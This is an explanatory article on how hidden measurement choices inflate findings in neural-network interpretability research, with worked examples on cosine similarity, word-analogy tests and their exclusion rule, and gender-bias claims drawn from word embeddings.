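# Hidden evaluation choices and inflated findings in research on neural network representations

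## What a claim about a model's representations rests on

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many rounds of arithmetic. Programmers write the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic. The values the network computes between input and output are its internal representations. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these representations stand for, and mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies the internal computations themselves. It is a young field, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four core hypotheses behind the field's methods and describes none of them as rigorously proven.

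Findings about a model's representations usually circulate as short claims, such as "this neuron detects cats", "that direction represents gender" or "the middle layers encode grammar". Each claim rests on a measurement that involved decisions the claim leaves out, and some of those decisions make the finding look bigger than it is.

### Vectors, neurons and directions

A *vector* is a list of numbers. Since a network can only do arithmetic, a language model first swaps each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) for a vector, the word's *embedding*. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose a tiny network makes do with two:

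cat = (4, 3)  dog = (3, 4)  car = (4, −3)

Drawn on paper, each is an arrow starting from zero. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows point the same way. Multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

All three arrows have length 5, so the cosine between cat and dog is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and between cat and car it is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Dog and car have a cosine of 0 because they are at right angles. The cosine ranges from 1, for arrows pointing the same way, to −1, for arrows pointing opposite ways. Length doesn't affect it, so (8, 6) has a cosine of 1 with cat.

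A *layer* takes in a vector and computes a new one. The numbers it computes are *activations*, and each hidden unit that produces one is a *neuron*. Suppose the tiny network has a layer with two neurons. Neuron A subtracts the second number of the embedding from the first, neuron B passes the second number on, and both replace a negative result with zero, as many real neurons do. The activations are then (1, 3) for cat, (0, 4) for dog and (7, 0) for car. A researcher might call A the car neuron, but would then have to decide how to account for its activation of 1 for cat. In work on language models, "neuron" normally means a hidden unit of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, one of the two main building blocks of these models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term that way.

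A *direction* is a way an arrow can point. We measure how strongly a word lies along a direction by multiplying and adding as before. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 4.8 for cat, 5.0 for dog and 0 for car, so someone could reasonably label it "animal", although neither of the two embedding numbers means "animal" by itself. Each neuron's axis is also a direction, but most directions mix several neurons. Much of the field assumes that networks store concepts as directions. The best-known evidence is a sum with word embeddings: king minus man plus woman equals queen. Barez and colleagues regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

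Researchers turned away from single neurons because these seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One suspected cause was *superposition*: a network with more concepts to store than neurons to store them in may give each concept its own combination of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as

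x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, called an *SAE feature*, from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction for the given input. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises the total of the strengths, so most strengths are zero and only a few features describe any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

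Superposition is still a hypothesis, and whether neurons are poor units for interpreting a model is again in dispute. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### Six decisions behind every finding

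Before researchers can put a number on the claim that the tiny network groups animals together, they have to choose the data, the unit to examine, the permitted answers, the comparison, the score, and which results to report.

The data so far are three words. Adding "jaguar", which is both an animal and a make of car, may make the grouping less clear. Findings also depend on the data in full-scale research. Shone and Dunlap say one reason researchers moved away from studying individual neurons was that explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset.

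A claim also depends on the unit of analysis, which could be a single number of the embedding, the whole embedding, a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature. The "animal" pattern above is clear in one of these units and blurred in others. Methods advertised as making few assumptions also require this choice. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even unsupervised methods assume something about which components to study, and that a neuron-by-neuron analysis will reveal little if the network spreads its information over combinations of neurons.

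When a measurement takes the form of a question, the result depends on which answers the researcher allows. The word nearest to "cat" is "cat" itself, with a cosine of 1, so the researcher excludes it and gets "dog", which is reasonable in this case. But the researcher also chooses which other words are candidates, and picking "dog" from two words is easier than picking it from twenty thousand.

Readers need a comparison to interpret a cosine similarity of 0.96. It would mean almost nothing if two random words in the same network scored 0.95 on average. If a study names no comparison, readers will measure the number against zero.

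The choice of score can change which word is nearest to cat, even when the network stays the same. If we add a fourth word, engine = (20, 0), its cosine with cat is 0.80, so dog remains the nearest neighbour. If we instead rank by the plain sum of products, also a common measure, without dividing by length, engine scores 80 and dog scores 24, so engine becomes the nearest neighbour.

Finally, a researcher who has run this procedure on fifty words chooses whether to report the five that look best in a figure, the average, or the whole list.

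*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), which borrows its principles from neuroscience, bases its scheme on the idea that measurement choices constrain every inference. This applies even to careful work. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Successful steering does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A researcher who had examined some other unit might have found a different structure that also worked.

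### When a choice is hidden

A *hidden evaluation choice* is a measurement decision that affects the result but that people usually leave out when they state the claim. *Inflation* is the part of the reported effect that disappears when someone reverses the choice or adds a proper comparison.

An evaluation choice can be hidden even when anyone could look it up, for example in a methods section, a footnote or the default settings of a software library. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one language model have one main job (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation). The essay says that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeats the 90% estimate without the thresholds. Leaving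 out such details is normal in a summary, but it hides a choice that the original disclosed.

In an invented study, a team reports that the nearest neighbour of an animal word in a language model is another animal 90% of the time. The team searched for neighbours in a list of 200 common nouns, half of them animals, because an earlier paper had used that list. The methods section mentions the list, but the abstract and everyone who quotes it leave it out. Repeating the search over the model's full vocabulary of 20,000 words gives a figure of 60%. The word list is a hidden evaluation choice, and it inflated the finding by 30 percentage points.

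The same team could have gone wrong in other ways:

- A bug: the script reads the labels one line out of step and marks "table" as an animal. Nobody decided on this, and nobody will defend it once it comes to light.
- Fraud: the program prints 60 and the author types 90.
- Deliberate selective reporting: the team tests eight models, gets 90% from one and about 60% from the rest, and writes up the one as if it were typical.

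Some choices are harmless conventions because they cannot change the result. For example, a team might rank neighbours by the angle between vectors instead of its cosine. The abstract may well omit this choice, but the ranking is the same either way because a smaller angle always means a larger cosine.

It is hard for outsiders to tell a hidden choice from deliberate selective reporting, because the difference depends on what the team knew and intended. The motive does not change how much the choice inflates the finding.

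### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists had already named the general problem. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions made while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to recruit more people, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and what to control for. In roughly 30 journal articles that measured reaction times, they found that responses were counted as too fast below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other cut-offs. A researcher can justify any of these because none is necessarily wrong.

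To show how far this can go, they ran an experiment with an impossible result. Students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to a control song, and then gave their dates of birth. The Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, and the difference was significant by the usual test, which is supposed to give a false positive only 5% of the time when there is no effect. Everything in the short write-up was true, and it mentioned that the analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father. The full write-up adds that there was a third song, that the team checked the results after about every ten participants, and that the students had answered a dozen or so questions. It also reports that without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to 0.9 years, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

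Simmons and colleagues also simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise for each of several situations. A researcher free to choose between two outcome measures, or their average, found an "effect" 9.5% of the time. If the researcher could also collect ten more observations per group after a disappointing result, choose whether to control for gender, and choose whether to drop one of three conditions, the rate rose to 61%. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recalled that everyone had known such practices were wrong but had thought of them as minor, like jaywalking, and that the simulations showed they were much more serious.

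Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the false positive rate can be inflated even when a researcher runs only one analysis. A test T depends on the data y and the researcher's choices φ. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the test is T(y; φ), and a 5% significance level gives the intended false positive rate. More often the choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would have left it alone if it were not. The researcher ran one test, but a different sample would have led to a different one, and the error rate has to account for both. Researchers tend to respond to this criticism by saying that they performed only one analysis, which Gelman and Loken accept but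 say does not address the problem.

Talk of cheating makes poor methods harder to notice. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, raises the concern that honest researchers with poor methods will conclude that their work is fine because they have not falsified anything.

The idea also applies to neural networks, though luck is often less of a worry there. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths would do little damage where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Network research can often meet those conditions, since a researcher can feed a model millions of inputs and rerun the computation exactly. The bigger worry is a default that a whole research community shares and that biases every study in the same direction. Repeating the study with the same code reproduces the inflated number, and a larger sample only estimates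 that number more precisely.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates the two problems in similar terms. Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, but not with measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. For example, researchers may show that they can decode a concept from a network's activations, then report that the network computes it.

### Three questions to put to a finding

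An evaluation choice matters to a claim if reversing it changes the result. In the invented study, reversing the choice of word list lowers the result from 90% to 60%. If the result had stayed at 90%, the word list would have been a harmless convention and the claim could stand as written.

*Does the gap over a fair baseline shrink?* A baseline is a simpler method or system whose score shows how much of a result needs no special explanation. The gap can grow even when the raw score falls. In the list of 200 nouns, a blind guess lands on an animal about half the time, so 90% beats guessing by 40 points. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 words in the full vocabulary are animal words. A blind guess then succeeds 1% of the time, so 60% beats it by 59 points and is stronger evidence against chance. But guessing is a weak baseline. If a program that only counts which words occur near each other in text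 reaches 55% on the same search, the network's lead is 5 points, and most of the grouping can be explained without a neural network.

The wording of the claim must change from "nearly always another animal" to "usually another animal", which is still correct. A claim that the network has found a grouping that simple word counts can't find would need much more support than 5 points.

An inflated finding may therefore still be partly true, and the true part is often the interesting one. The Beatles effect had no true part, because it came entirely from chance and flexible analysis. The animal grouping is a third smaller than reported but is still a real regularity in the embeddings. A critic who rejected it along with the 90% figure would be making about the same kind of mistake as the team that reported that figure.

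## The word-analogy test and the rule that bars the question's own words

The claim that king minus man plus woman equals queen rests on a test with a precise scoring procedure. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) described the test in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, where they compared ways of learning word embeddings from text. Two of the methods were new. One learns vectors by predicting a word from the words around it, and the other by predicting the surrounding words from the word. Both became known as word2vec, after their software. Earlier papers had typically printed a few words with their nearest neighbours and left readers to judge by eye, whereas the new test gave a percentage score.

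### How the test works

The researchers wrote lists of word pairs by hand for 14 relations, among them capitals and countries, male and female words, and singular and plural nouns. They formed each question from two pairs in the same list. For instance, a list of 68 large American cities and their states gave about 2,500 questions like "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?" The full set, usually called the Google test set, has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions.

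In symbols, a question reads a : a* :: b : ?, and the expected answer is b*. In the famous example a is man, a* is woman, b is king and b* is queen. The difference a* − a is the *offset*, the step that leads from man to woman. The procedure adds this step to king and looks for the word whose vector points most nearly the same way as the result:

answer = argmax cos(x, a* − a + b), for any word x except a, a* and b

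"Argmax" means the x that gives the highest value. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong. A random guess from a large vocabulary would almost never succeed. In one comparison using only questions made up of the 30,000 most frequent words, accuracy rose from 13.4% with the smallest vectors and least text to 50.4% with the largest vectors and most text.

The last part of the formula is the *exclusion rule*, the convention that a word-analogy test may not return any of the words in the question. The 2013 paper mentions it in one parenthesis in the results section: "we discard the input question words during this search". The paper's introduction describes the king example without the rule, as a sum whose closest word is Queen, and most people know the finding in that form.

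Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed what the formula amounts to. If every vector has length 1, the word that maximises the cosine above also maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The test therefore looks for a word that is similar to king, similar to woman and unlike man. One large similarity can swamp the other two. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" the sum favours Mosul (0.748) over Iraq (0.655), because Mosul is so similar to Baghdad, although Iraq is more similar to England. Levy and Goldberg replaced the sum with a product:

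cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. For embeddings, they first rescaled each cosine to run from 0 to 1. Iraq now scores higher than Mosul, 0.736 to 0.691, and accuracy on the Google test set rose from 62.7% to 66.7%. The exclusion rule applies to this version too. Researchers call the two formulas 3CosAdd and 3CosMul.

### A worked example

Take an invented embedding of five words:

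man = (1, 1)  woman = (1, 1.6)  king = (5, 1)  queen = (5, 2.4)  cabbage = (−1, 3)

The offset from man to woman is (0, 0.6), and adding it to king gives the target (5, 1.6). The table lists each word's cosine with that target and with the targets we get by omitting or subtracting the offset.

| Word | Offset added: (5, 1.6) | Offset ignored: (5, 1) | Offset subtracted: (5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
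| king | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| queen | 0.991 | 0.969 | 0.933 |
| man | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.761 |
| woman | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.596 |
| cabbage | −0.012 | −0.124 | −0.240 |

King is the nearest word to the target, so the arithmetic taken literally gives "man is to woman as king is to king". Queen comes second and wins only because the rule bars king. Queen also wins if we ignore the offset, or even if we subtract it and move king away from the feminine side, because the rule removes the three question words and leaves cabbage as the only competitor. A real vocabulary has far more competitors, but the expected answer may still be closer to b than any of them for reasons unrelated to the offset.

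The unrestricted arithmetic can also mislead, because it can fail even when gender is a perfectly consistent direction in the embedding. In this example, the step from king to queen is (0, 1.4), which is longer than the step from man to woman but points in exactly the same direction, and the arithmetic still returns king.

The margin is small enough that other choices can change the result. If we scale all five vectors to length 1, as the three-cosine version assumes, queen scores higher than king without any exclusion rule, 0.870 to 0.854. Queen also scores higher with the product formula, 0.933 to 0.919. These changes help less on real embeddings.

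### From "queen" to a gender direction

Many researchers took correct answers on the test as evidence that embeddings store relations as consistent offsets. For gender, the argument needs four premises:

1. The word nearest to king − man + woman is queen.
2. Queen would not have won without the offset from man to woman.
3. The offset helped because the step from king to queen points the same way.
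4. Other male words lead to their own female counterparts by a step in that direction too.

If all four hold, it is fair to say that gender is a consistent direction in the embedding. A correct answer under the exclusion rule establishes only that queen is the nearest of the remaining words, which doesn't show that any of the four holds.

### With the question's words allowed

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without the rule on embeddings learned from web pages and Wikipedia. The nearest word to the target was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so it was the correct answer in at most about 2%. The first premise, taken literally, is therefore false for nearly every question.

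Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the comparison on widely used embeddings that Google had trained on news text. Their figures give the share of all questions answered correctly:

| Formula | With the exclusion rule | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (3CosAdd) | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Product (3CosMul) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

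The product formula scores one point higher than the sum formula with the rule and 26 points higher without it, so the rule also hid most of the difference between them.

An accuracy of 0.21 is well above the highest accuracy consistent with Linzen's figures. The embeddings were different, and the worked example suggests that details such as scaling might also matter, so the size of the drop should not be treated as constant. Linzen found that the word returned was nearly always b, the third word of the question, while Nissim and colleagues found that it was mostly the second. Some of this disagreement may come from how the question is ordered. "Man is to woman as king is to what?" and "man is to king as woman is to what?" produce the same sum, but king is third in one and second in the other.

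People who use the standard software may never notice the rule, because the code of word2vec and of gensim, a popular library for working with embeddings, removes the question's words before it returns an answer. Nissim and colleagues had to edit the code to allow those words as answers. Several papers had mentioned the rule, but they judged that it was not common knowledge in the field, let alone outside it. The rule matters a great deal for claims about gender bias, because the barred word may be the unbiased answer.

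The rule can also lower a score. The past tense of "split" is "split" and the capital of Singapore is Singapore, so a test that bars the question's words makes these answers impossible.

A reasonable defence of the rule is that anyone who understands the question "man is to woman as king is to what?" knows that "king" is not the answer, so the formula shouldn't have to consider it. Linzen raises this point and replies that the knowledge is then in the procedure for solving analogies. That is fine if the goal is a good analogy solver, but it is a problem if the solver's success is used as evidence about the geometry of the embedding, because part of that success came from outside the embedding.

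The formula may not describe how people solve analogies anyway. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, return to an earlier collection of 26,265 human answers to 846 analogy problems. The researchers who collected the answers had found that simple rules, such as choosing a word close to b, described the full range of answers better than the offset did. Liu and colleagues had people rate answers from humans and from six language models. The better-rated answers fitted the offset more closely, when measured in a separate word embedding. The offset thus seems to describe which analogies people find good better than it describes how they come up with them.

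A second defence is that failing the unrestricted test doesn't show that offsets are inconsistent. In the worked example, queen is closer to the target than king only if adding the offset from man to woman moves the target about halfway to queen or further, so a shorter step fails even if it is in the right direction.

### How much the offset adds

To find out whether the offset does any work, Linzen compared the standard method with simpler ones that keep the exclusion rule but drop or misuse the offset:

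- ONLY-B returns the word nearest to b and ignores both a and a*.
- IGNORE-A returns the word nearest to a* + b.
- ADD-OPPOSITE subtracts the offset from b.

For plurals, ONLY-B was right 70% of the time. Once the question's own words are excluded, the word nearest to a singular noun such as "banana" is very often its plural, so ONLY-B can find the answer without any information about how other nouns form their plurals. Even ADD-OPPOSITE reached 45%. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "worst", so success there is much better evidence that the offset matters. The standard method beat the baselines in every category, but the margin varied widely. The second premise therefore needs to be checked separately for each relation.

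Linzen also reversed the questions. If a constant step leads from city to state, the same step backwards should lead from state to city. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For US cities it fell from .69 to .17, and for common capitals from .90 to .53. Some of the fall for US cities comes from the questions themselves, since California has many cities and only one counts as correct, but this explanation doesn't apply to capitals. Across categories, the change in the standard method's accuracy had a correlation of .72 with the change in ONLY-B's, which suggests that much of the change depends on which words happen to be close neighbours.

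The baselines can also change which embedding looks best. Linzen trained three embeddings that differed in how many words on either side of a word counted as its context. The baseline scores below are calculated from the leads the paper reports.

| Context on each side | Standard method | ONLY-B | IGNORE-A | Lead over ONLY-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | .53 | .11 | .12 | .42 |
| 5 words | .60 | .24 | .31 | .36 |
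| 10 words | .58 | .25 | .32 | .33 |

Of the three embeddings, the one with the lowest raw accuracy has the largest lead, so it provides the most evidence for consistent offsets.

### Whether the offsets are parallel

Searching by direction alone tests the third premise. Levy and Goldberg did this by choosing the x that maximises cos(x − b, a* − a), and accuracy on the Google test set dropped to 14.5%. The drop does not necessarily refute the premise, because the search ignores distance and many words lie in roughly the feminine direction from king without being royal. On another test, which supplied a short list of related candidates, direction alone scored 44.8% and the sum scored 38.5%. Direction therefore seems to carry some information once something else has narrowed the candidates.

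Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, took the standard score apart. Write o₁ for the offset a* − a and o₂ for the offset b* − b. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the correct answer is

(b + o₁) · b* = b · b* + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · b

where the dot stands for the plain sum of products. The first term measures how similar king and queen are. The second measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is supposed to be about. The third doesn't depend on the answer at all. In the worked example the terms are 27.4, 0.84 and 0.6, so 95% of the total comes from the similarity of king and queen.

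Fournier and colleagues found the same imbalance in the Google News embeddings. The agreement between offsets was nearly always positive, but usually much smaller than the similarity within pairs.

They also corrected a tempting explanation for why b keeps winning, namely that offsets are too short to get away from it. This is what happens in the worked example, but in the real embeddings the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is that they don't agree enough. For vectors of length 1, b beats b* roughly whenever

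o₁ · o₂ < 1 − cos(b, b*)

The two offsets must be similar enough to make up for the whole distance between b and b*, and they can share a real direction without being that similar.

### One pair or many

A single pair is a noisy sample of a relation. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, point out that Queen is also a band, so the word turns up in many contexts where "king" does not. Its vector will differ from king's for reasons unrelated to gender. They therefore replaced the single offset with an average over many pairs:

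answer = argmax cos(x, b + mean of a* − mean of a)

With word2vec embeddings, the average accuracy over the 14 relations of the Google test set rose from 66.6% to 78.3%. With GloVe, another common method for learning embeddings, it rose from 67.8% to 74.2%. The share of all questions answered correctly with GloVe, the figure papers usually report, barely changed, from 79.6% to 79.1%. That figure gives most weight to the relations with the most questions, such as countries and capitals.

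This supports the idea that pairs share a direction, because averaging removes what is specific to each pair and keeps what they have in common. But Drozd and colleagues also found relations that no average offset could recover. Their other method, LRCos, trains a simple classifier to estimate how likely a word is to belong to the target class, such as female words, and multiplies that estimate by the word's similarity to b. They tested it on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 pairs each. For relations that form new words, such as bake and baker, word2vec embeddings scored 11.2% with a single offset, 15.2% with an average offset and 45.6% with LRCos.

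So the information was in the embedding, but mostly not as a constant step from one word to another. LRCos requires only that the target words form a recognisable class and that the right one be close to b. An analogy test that checks only for a constant step can underestimate the information in an embedding as well as overestimate it.

### Right pairs against shuffled pairs

Parallel offsets can also arise when the embedding does not encode which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the embedding and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital will point in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing.

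Fournier and colleagues designed two measures to tell these cases apart. Neither requires a search for an answer, so the exclusion rule doesn't apply. The *offset concentration score* is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. For the *pairing consistency score*, they shuffled the second words of the pairs 50 times and measured how often two true offsets were closer to parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means they are always more parallel.

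These are the results for word2vec on BATS, next to the accuracy of the standard test:

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | .295 | .111 | .851 | .686 | .099 |
| Word formation (able, unable) | .156 | .088 | .679 | .158 | .005 |
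| World knowledge (capitals, male and female) | .198 | .170 | .559 | .198 | .203 |
| Word meaning (synonyms, antonyms) | .031 | .015 | .539 | .063 | .006 |

Inflection shows a regularity, since true pairs are clearly more parallel than shuffled ones. This holds even though the test finds the right answer less than 10% of the time without the exclusion rule. The second defence of the rule therefore has solid evidence, at least for grammar.

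World knowledge, the group that includes male and female words, looks much weaker. Its offsets are fairly parallel, but shuffled pairs are nearly as parallel. When Fournier and colleagues combined the first words of one such relation with the second words of another, concentration was .260, higher than for the true pairs. Most of the apparent direction in this group seems to come from words clustering by class. The .559 is an average over the group's relations, so the result for gender might be better or worse, but the average gives little support to the fourth premise as a general claim about facts of this kind.

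World knowledge is also the only group whose accuracy doesn't fall when the question's words are allowed as answers. One likely reason is that the right answer may already be in the question. BATS includes relations between things and their colours and between countries and their languages, and a question may pair two things that are both red.

The concentration scores help to explain why averaging works. For a relation with N pairs, the average cosine between an offset and the mean direction is

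√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × concentration)

With 50 pairs and a concentration of .295, the formula gives an average cosine of about .56 between the offsets and their mean, so a typical offset agrees with the mean direction much better than with another single offset. But even 50 unrelated offsets would have an average cosine of .14 with their own mean, because each contributes to it.

The standard test can rank embeddings wrongly, as it did in Linzen's experiment. Numberbatch, an embedding that also draws on a database of general knowledge, scores .360 on inflection against word2vec's .686, but its pairing consistency is higher, at .924 against .851. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the field should drop the test and that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities.

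### Why analogies arise at all

Recent theory gives a reason to expect some regularity of this kind, based more on the text than on the network. Levy and Goldberg found an early hint of this when they also tested vectors made only of weighted counts of neighbouring words. With the product formula, these vectors scored 68.2% on the Google test set, slightly more than the neural embeddings. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the training preserves patterns already present in the counts.

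Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the pattern from a simple model of language. Let M(i, j) be the number of times that words i and j occur near each other, divided by the number we would expect by chance. The model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and assumes that each attribute affects the word's company independently. M is then a product with one factor for each attribute:

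M(i, j) = M₁(i, j) × M₂(i, j) × M₃(i, j) × …

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log M has a separate term for each attribute. Word2vec and GloVe learn vectors whose products approximate log M, or something close to it. In the model, each word's vector is therefore a fixed vector plus one contribution per attribute. Going from man to woman changes only the feminine contribution, and so does going from king to queen. The rest cancels, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly if the vectors have enough dimensions.

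The result holds even with random noise in the counts or with most words removed from the vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues also took counts from Wikipedia and set to zero the number of times the two words of a pair, such as king and queen, occur together, and accuracy hardly changed. The relation between the two words comes mainly from how often each appears with thousands of other words.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, explain how training produces this structure. They solved the training equations for a close approximation to word2vec and checked the solution against models trained on Wikipedia. Training adds the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence counts to the vectors one after another until no dimensions are left. The training objective does not reward analogies. *Symmetry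 in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and traces geometric patterns in both transformers and word embeddings to symmetries in how words co-occur.

A parallelogram can also follow from geometry alone. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people, one for each combination of writing or not and being published or not. If an embedding has to represent both facts exactly in as few dimensions as possible, the four vectors must form a parallelogram. The paper distinguishes this result from analogies in trained embeddings, which are only approximate and which it attributes to co-occurrence statistics.

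Barring king makes a large difference in real embeddings, where the sum only approximates queen, but none in the model of Korchinski and colleagues, where the sum lands exactly on queen. Their accuracy formula searches the whole vocabulary, with no stated exclusion, so a reader who wants to compare their Wikipedia scores with older results would need to check the code to see whether the rule was applied. They also acknowledge that the model simplifies language a good deal. A word like "bank" has several meanings, and a single list of attributes can't describe which words appear near it in all of them.

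## Bias claims drawn from analogies

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used the arithmetic behind the king and queen analogy as evidence about society. They used the Google News embeddings to complete analogies about jobs and got stereotypes, including the one in the title and "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse." They warned that software built on such embeddings could pass the stereotypes on. For instance, a search engine might rank John's web page above Mary's when someone looks for a computer science student.

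Other researchers and popular articles repeated the examples, usually without the exclusion rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues do mention it, in an appendix.

### The answer the software could not give

The obvious unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is "doctor", but the exclusion rule bars it, so the program has to return a different word regardless of what the embedding contains.

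Nissim and colleagues re-ran the famous questions with the sum formula, the product formula and a third formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues had designed. The sum and the product gave the same answers:

| Question | Sum or product, with the rule | Sum or product, without it | Third formula, restricted | Third formula, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
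| he is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

"Nurse" comes back only for he and she. The best-known wording, with man and woman, doesn't produce it in any of these runs.

The third formula produces "he is to doctor as she is to nurse" even without restrictions. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the formula scores a pair of words by the difference between their vectors. The difference between "doctor" and itself is zero, so the formula can hardly ever return "doctor" as the answer.

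The unrestricted answer "doctor" is also poor evidence that an embedding is fair. Linzen found that a search that allows the question's own words nearly always returns one of them. For example, it returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to what?", which doesn't show that the embedding treats kings and queens alike. Excluding the question's words makes the unbiased answer impossible, but allowing them makes it almost automatic.

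The full lists are more informative than the top answer. Nissim and colleagues printed the ten best answers in both directions in the first version of their paper. Going from man to woman, the list after "doctor" is gynecologist, nurse, doctors, physician, pediatrician, nurse practitioner, obstetrician, ob-gyn, midwife. Going from woman to man, it is physician, doctors, surgeon, dentist, cardiologist, neurologist, neurosurgeon, urologist and "Doctor", capitalized. Some of the difference probably comes from the patients' sex, since gynecologists treat women and urologists are often associated with men, but that doesn't explain why nurses appear only in the first list and neurosurgeons only in the second. So the lists suggest a stereotype, even though "doctor" is the top answer in both.

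A result from Bolukbasi and colleagues partly answers the complaint about the rule. They altered the embedding so that gender-neutral words, such as most job titles, were equally close to "he" and "she". In the altered embedding, "he" is to "doctor" as "she" is to "physician". For a neutral word, the "he" and "she" terms of the sum formula cancel. Because the rule excludes "doctor" itself, the answer is the word nearest to it. A near-synonym can therefore be a sign that bias is absent, even under the rule, if the reader knows to interpret it that way. If a job has no near-synonym, the nearest remaining word will be some other job, which may look like a stereotype by accident.

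### The distance threshold and the vocabulary

In the standard test a person supplies three words. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted the embedding to supply more of the analogy, so they gave it only "she" and "he" and searched for pairs of words x and y that differ in the same way. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the score of a pair is

cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here |x − y| is the distance between the two word vectors and δ is a threshold, which they set to 1. At that distance the vectors have a cosine of 0.5.

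The threshold is justified because, without it, the best y in "he is to x as she is to y" is usually an extreme word such as "her", which is much more feminine than nearly any x. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for pairs whose difference matched she − he in both length and direction, but they got pairs such as "seventh inning" and "eighth inning", which have little to do with gender.

They then asked ten US crowd workers about each of the 150 best pairs. At least five workers rated 72 of the pairs as appropriate analogies and 29 as stereotypes. The stereotypes included sewing/carpentry and nurse/surgeon. This is much better evidence than a single striking example, because it shows how many of the rated pairs were stereotypes and the researchers did not choose the jobs. Nissim and colleagues agree that the formula leaves less room for subjective choices.

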